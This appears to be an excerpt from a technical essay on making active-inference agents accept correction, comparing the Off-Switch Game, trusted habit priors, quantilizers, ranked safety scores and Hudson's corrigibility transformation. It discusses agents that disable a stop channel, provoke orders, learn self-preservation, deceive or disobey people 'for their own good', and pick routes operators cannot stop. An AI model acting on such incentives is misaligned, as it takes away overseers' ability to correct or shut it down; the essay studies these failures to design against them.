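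Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a person's empowerment can be high while their chance of getting what they want is zero. Empowerment doesn't depend on the person's goals, so swapping the wires on a working set of controls leaves it unchanged. A robot that always stopped on "go" and went on "stop" would still give its operator a full bit of influence.

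## Designs that do not rely on one precision setting

No single β made the parcel robot easy to correct in every case. Raising β helped when the robot treated an order as evidence of danger, but it weakened the effect of a preference for obeying whose strength was fixed in nats. Other designs change what the robot is unsure about, which policies it favours by default, or what its preferences reward, instead of changing β. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from theorems and from agents that do not use active inference.

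### Uncertainty about the goal

Suppose the operator wants the parcel in one of two rooms, A or B, and the robot considers the two equally likely. A designer could represent this uncertainty by averaging two candidate preference priors, one with a probability of 0.99 for room A and 0.01 for room B, and the other with the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each room. This flat C makes the robot indifferent between the rooms, so it has no reason to ask which one is right.

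Asking becomes valuable if the robot keeps the candidates separate and treats the operator's wish as a hidden state. Without asking, either room has an expected log preference of (ln 0.99 + ln 0.01)/2, or −2.31. Once the operator answers, the robot can pick the right room, which has a log preference of −0.01. Asking first therefore raises the expected log preference by 2.3 nats, in addition to any information gain. Only a planner that branches on the answer includes this benefit, so the standard planner would count just the 0.693 nats of information.

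If the robot gives room A a probability p of at least one half, asking is worth 4.6 × (1 − p) nats, which is 0.46 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.99. The 4.6 is the difference in log preference between the right room and the wrong one, so sharper candidates increase the value of asking. The robot stops asking when it becomes certain which candidate is correct.

Averaging probabilities can also nearly remove a prohibition. Suppose one candidate gives damage to a person a probability of 10^−12, and the other gives it 0.5 because its designer forgot about damage. The average probability is 0.25, so the penalty drops from 27.6 nats to 1.4. If the robot instead keeps both candidates and averages their log preferences, the penalty is 14.2 nats.

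*The Off-Switch Game* analyses when uncertainty about a person's utility makes a robot accept correction. The robot is designed to maximise that utility. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose its action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, but waiting is worth 0.8 if the person always decides correctly. With a person who does, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

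The result can change if the person makes mistakes. With a 5% error rate, waiting is still the best option, with a value of 0.74. But if the robot estimates the chance of a bad action at below 2.6%, acting at once is better, because the person's mistakes would lose more value than their corrections would save. The paper's example is a driverless car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

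Increasing the sharpness β strengthens whichever tendency the robot already has. When the chance of a bad action is 20%, the robot waits 97% of the time at β = 10 and γ = 1. When that chance is 1%, it waits 42% of the time at β = 10 and 5% at β = 100.

*The Off-Switch Game* shows that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Overconfidence makes the robot hard to correct, but a designer can't fix this by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would then achieve little, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

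The robot must also be able to learn something about its goal from the person's decision. If it models the off switch as a random event, waiting never beats the better of its other two options. In an active-inference agent, the likelihood A would therefore have to link the operator's orders to the hidden goal. In the game, the person is also the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn the goal from that source and then decide for itself.

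The system in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) already uses expected free energy to choose a language model's replies, partly to learn about the user. A reply scores well if the user's response is expected to reveal more about the user's state or to match a preferred outcome. The user's state here is not an operator's goal, but a designer could represent a goal in the same way.

### Agents that model people

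The agents that Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose would use a model of people's minds to infer what they want. Because such agents minimise G, they would be curious about people and might ask about their plans and well-being. They might also learn to obey, because disobedience surprises the person who gave the order, and surprise counts as harm in this proposal.

Obedience would then be only a means of preventing harm. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues accept that a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good, and that it would disobey explicit orders if it thought that was best for them. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough.

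They also expect the agent to learn to protect its own existence, because it can prevent harm only while it exists. That would restore a reason to avoid shutdown. They rank this learned preference below preventing harm and obeying orders, but the agent's model determines what counts as harm. If an operator stops the agent because that model is wrong, the agent may conclude from the same model that it should disobey.

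Researchers have built a simpler version. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated pairs of agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. An agent scores its actions by

G = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(other),

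where λ is the weight it gives to the other player's outcome. With equal weights, the agents cooperated with each other in more than half of the rounds once λ passed about 0.4, and in more than 80% at 0.5. Predicting the other player was not enough. Agents with λ = 0 mostly defected even when they learned a model of their opponent.

The more caring agent was easy to exploit. With λ = 0.6 against an opponent with λ = 0, it kept cooperating while the opponent defected, and lost by 5 points a round. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating beats defecting by 5λ − p − 1, which is positive for every p once λ exceeds 0.4. Predicting p more accurately therefore can't make the agent stop cooperating. An assistant with a fixed concern for everyone it meets would have the same weakness, so its designer would also have to specify whose interests count.

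The game has no operator and no stop order, so it doesn't test obedience. It is also little help in understanding β, because the agents choose actions from the payoffs and their C doesn't affect the choice. Albarracin and colleagues show that multiplying the weights on both players' outcomes by the same factor only makes choices more consistent. The ratio of the weights determines which action the agent favours, as it does with the parcel robot's preferences for delivering and obeying.

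### A trusted habit prior

A fixed habit prior, E, limits how far planning can move an agent away from behaviour its designer trusts. The choice rule divides E(π) × exp(−γG(π)) by the sum of that product over all policies. The product is at most E(π) × exp(−γG_min), where G_min is the lowest G of any policy. The sum is at least exp(−γG_max), because the habit probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

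P(π) ≤ E(π) × exp(γ(G_max − G_min)).

Planning can multiply the probability of any policy or group of policies by at most this exponential factor. The limit depends only on the range of G, so it holds even if the designer chose the wrong preferences.

Suppose γ = 1, R varies by 1 and policies differ by at most 0.693 nats of information. The factor is 5.4 at β = 1, 40 at β = 3 and about 44,000 at β = 10. If all harmful policies together have a habit probability of one in a million, planning can raise it to at most 5.4 in a million at β = 1, but to 4.4% at β = 10. Above β = 13.1, the formula no longer limits this probability.

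Replacing G_max with the average G under the habit prior gives a tighter limit, which can stay useful even when a severe penalty widens the range of G. The replacement is valid because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. With it, a penalty of 27.6 nats on policies with a habit probability of one in a million adds only about 0.00003 to the exponent.

The limit applies to each decision separately. Over 100 decisions at β = 1, the chance of at least one harmful choice stays below about 0.05%. But if harm requires ten unusual choices in a row, the factors multiply, and the limit for the whole sequence is more than 20 million times its habit probability.

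*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an optimiser with the same form as this choice rule. In its example, an agent controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The agent has the same values except that it mistakenly gives the crash 1. The table shows how often it would cause a crash at γ = 1 if all its options were equally informative. The trusted habit prior gives the crash a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other options.

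| β | Crash, flat habit prior | Crash, trusted habit prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 70% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 99% | 31% |
| 100 | above 99.99% | 98.5% |

The habit prior allows the designer to use a higher β, but at β = 100 the mistaken preference wins anyway.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantilizer sets a limit that doesn't depend on β. It ranks the options by score, keeps the best ones until their combined probability under a trusted distribution reaches q, and picks among them in proportion to their trusted probabilities. Under the formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this can raise an option's probability by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.1, a harmful option with a trusted probability of one in a million can reach at most one in 100,000, however high its score.

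A quantilizer also gets the highest average score that such a cap allows, because it gives the best options as much probability as it can. For example, if R is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a large number of equally trusted policies, an active-inference agent without curiosity at β = 10 and γ = 1 makes the best policy ten times as probable and gets an average R of 0.90. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 also makes no policy more than ten times as probable, but it averages 0.95. The active-inference agent is also riskier when one policy scores far above all the others, because it could make that policy up to 22,000 times as probable, compared with ten times for the quantilizer.

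Both designs need a trustworthy starting distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer doesn't require every action to be safe. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is probably fine. Where the trusted distribution should come from is an open question. A designer could count the actions of careful people, but this would copy their mistakes and help little with tasks people can't do. If the agent keeps learning habits from its own behaviour, as Chen and colleagues' mice did in training, the bound applies to a prior the designer never approved.

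### An acceptable range instead of a peak

A preference prior can also be flat over a range of acceptable outcomes and fall steeply outside it. A thermostat's prior might give equal probability to every reading from 18 to 22 degrees and very low probability to the rest. Within that range, the agent doesn't prefer one temperature to another, so even a weak preference for obeying can determine what it does.

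Suppose an operator asks the parcel robot to pause for 20 minutes, and obeying is worth a fixed 3 nats. If R falls by 1 for every hour before the parcel arrives, the pause reduces R by 1/3. At γ = 1, the robot obeys 42% of the time at β = 10 and 0.09% of the time at β = 30. If instead all arrival times between 2:00 and 4:00 are equally good, and the pause delays the arrival from 2:30 to 2:50, the robot obeys 95% of the time at every β.

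This protection disappears near the edge of the range. If the pause delays the parcel from 3:50 to 4:10, and R falls by 1 per hour after four o'clock, the robot obeys only 12% of the time at β = 30. An order to cancel the delivery always leads to an outcome outside the range. A range therefore makes an agent tolerant of small corrections, but it doesn't solve the shutdown problem.

A theorem by Cross and colleagues gives some support to broad goals. They assume that training leaves the agent's values equal to people's values in all but a certain share of the world's states. They call the remaining errors catastrophic if any sufficiently powerful optimiser with those values would bring about the states that people consider worst. If people rate no state as perfect, one wrong value can be enough. In a world of 1,000 states of which people rate 100 as perfect, it generally takes 101 errors,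 because the agent has to undervalue all 100 perfect states and overvalue a terrible one.

Fewer errors can still do damage. If the agent correctly values those 100 states but mistakenly rates one terrible state as equally good, an optimiser that picks evenly among its top choices will bring about the terrible state about 1% of the time. The theorem also concerns what people value, so it gives no reason to widen an agent's range beyond what those people would accept.

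In active inference, a flat preference over a range also favours varied outcomes, as it did with the vase. If the thermostat gives five whole-degree readings equal probability, it prefers a heater that produces all five at random to one that always produces 20 degrees. With a flat habit prior and γ = 1, it picks the random heater 83% of the time. To make the thermostat indifferent between the heaters, a designer could set a preference only for being inside or outside the range, and treat the exact reading the way Champion and colleagues' planner treats omitted variables.

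Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues suggest a similar idea, setting a soft threshold for a person's well-being, but they did not build it. Grimbly and colleagues simulated a forager with one feature of this design, a very large penalty once a bodily need became critical. The forager also had graded preferences for food and water before that point, so the results don't show what a flat range would do.

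### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate scores and weights them so that safety always outweighs the task. "Corrigible" describes an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. In each round, the assistant can act without approval, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. The scores, from the highest weight to the lowest, are:

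- Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval and −1 for switching itself off.
- Access to the switch: a penalty for changing whether the off switch works.
- Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
- Caution: a penalty for changing how well various other aims could be met, compared with doing nothing.
- Task: the ordinary value of the work, which can't exceed a fixed limit.

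Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest caution penalty that has to outweigh it is 0.5. Weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the assistant always waits for approval, and waiting scores at least 1 point more than the alternatives. If the smallest caution penalty is 0.01 instead, the weight on caution has to exceed 200.

The parcel robot got a high score for stopping when ordered, which gave it a reason to provoke orders. The deference score avoids this problem because Nayebi's assistant gets the same +1 for waiting whether the person then approves the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant also can't gain by lying to the person or by changing the chance of shutdown, because truthfulness and caution outweigh the task.

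Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, because he doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Nayebi's assistant could still describe the danger truthfully while waiting.

A designer could use the sum of the weighted scores as R in an active-inference agent. The theorem assumes an assistant that always takes the best option and has no curiosity. If the agent instead samples its actions at γ = 1, and waiting scores 1 point more than a single, equally informative alternative, it waits 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. If acting would also answer a fifty-fifty question, waiting is the better option only if β exceeds 0.693.

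Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still be harmful, and that an agent can be beneficial without being corrigible. The proof that this design benefits people assumes that they always switch the assistant off when its proposal is worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. An assistant that waits for approval before every action also requires a lot of human attention.

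For an assistant with learned scores, the theorem limits the chance of failure in a single round. With the weights above, the limit is 3.2 × (planning error + 4 × the largest error in the total score). If both errors are 0.01, the assistant could still fail in up to 16% of rounds.

The theorem for several rounds has a much stricter condition. It uses a discount factor, d, which is the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. Each safety margin must exceed 2d/(1 − d) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight at its maximum. One of these margins is always smaller than the weight on caution, and the sum is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8d/(1 − d) is below 1, which means d must be below 1/9.

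A reward two rounds away would then count for less than 1.3% of its value. The theorem therefore applies only to very impatient agents, but Thornley's theorem about patience suggests that patient agents give up the most to avoid shutdown.

In the 2025 version, Nayebi calls the framework implementable and suggests how to estimate each score in current language models. Nayebi is more cautious in the 2026 version, stating that the results are not a ready-made solution for such models. Both versions are theoretical and include no tests of the design in an agent.

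### Removing the reason to avoid correction

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, modifies an agent's goal so that it gains nothing by preventing an update. An update can be a change of goal or a shutdown. The method has three steps:

1. Let the agent reject any update at no cost.
2. Estimate the long-term value of each action under the original goal, assuming that the agent rejects all updates.
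3. Reward the agent immediately with this estimate, plus a small bonus if it accepts updates.

Suppose, as before, that a stop order has a probability of 0.3 and that disabling the order channel reduces R by 0.2. Under the original goal, disabling the channel was worth 0.8 and leaving it open was worth 0.7. If the robot can reject orders without penalty, leaving the channel open is worth 1, because the robot would finish the delivery anyway. The new goal uses this value of 1 and adds a bonus for accepting the order. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the channel, and the bonus gives it a reason to obey.

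Leaving the channel open is now better by 0.2, so sharper preferences make the robot more responsive. At γ = 1, when both options are equally informative, it leaves the channel open 88% of the time at β = 10 and over 99.99% at β = 50. Under the original goal, it did so 27% and 1% of the time. The bonus also has to outweigh any extra information the robot would gain by rejecting an order. If that gain is 0.693 nats, a bonus of 0.1 is enough only when β is above 6.9.

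The method works only if disabling the channel puts the robot at some disadvantage, since otherwise the robot is indifferent between disabling it and leaving it open. The robot's original goal must also not include preventing updates as an end in itself. The guarantee that performance stays the same further assumes that the robot's goal affects the world only through its actions.

Hudson tested the method on reinforcement-learning agents in two grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross two tiles on its way to a target. Each tile had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown, but only one tile's shutdown was legitimate, and the agent could disable either tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89% of tests when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the legitimate one was, close to the tile's 90% chance of triggering one. Four other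 kinds of agent, including some with extra rewards for shutting down, accepted it less than 10% of the time.

In the other grid world, agents collected fruit. Picking certain unripe fruits usually triggered an update that would make the agent collect only ripe ones. Agents with the transformed goal accepted 95% to 98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for standard agents. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted 96% when fruit was plentiful but only 74% when it was scarce.

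Such a reward can also encourage agents to provoke updates. Hudson reports in the main text that the agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for fruit that would trigger an update. In the appendix, Hudson adds that they did not fully adopt this strategy, even though it would have earned them the most reward.

These small tests show that agents can learn the transformed goal, but they don't show how it would work in active inference, where information gain also affects the agent's choices. Hudson also notes that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone sends an update, and that accepting updates helps only if people know what to change.

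Thornley proposes a different way to remove the incentive. The agent has preferences only between runs of equal length, so it doesn't prefer a long run to a short one. As Hudson describes it, the agent makes decisions as if it couldn't affect how long it will keep acting.

G gives every policy a number, so the standard scheme can't leave two policies unranked. A designer could approximate the proposal by giving each run length a fixed weight that the robot's actions don't change. With weights of 0.3 for a stopped run and 0.7 for a full one, leaving the channel open is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Disabling it makes a stop less likely but doesn't change the weights, so disabling is worth 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.5. The robot therefore prefers to leave the channel open at every β above zero.

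One reason to compare runs of equal length is specific to active inference. Log preferences for discrete outcomes are never positive, so each additional step tends to raise G. In the T-maze, even a guaranteed reward adds 0.41 nats to G per step. If a shutdown ended the sum, an agent comparing raw totals could prefer a short run just because it has fewer steps.

Hudson objects that fixed weights can give very unlikely events a large influence. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a hospital ward, where operators almost never stop it because a stopped robot would block the beds. The shortcut is worth 1.2 if the robot gets through and −5 if it is stopped. With a weight of 0.3 on stopping, the shortcut scores −0.66, against 0.7 for the ordinary route. The robot would avoid the ward even if the real chance of a stop were one in a million. Using the real chance for each route would correct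 this, but it would also reward the robot for choosing routes where operators can't stop it.
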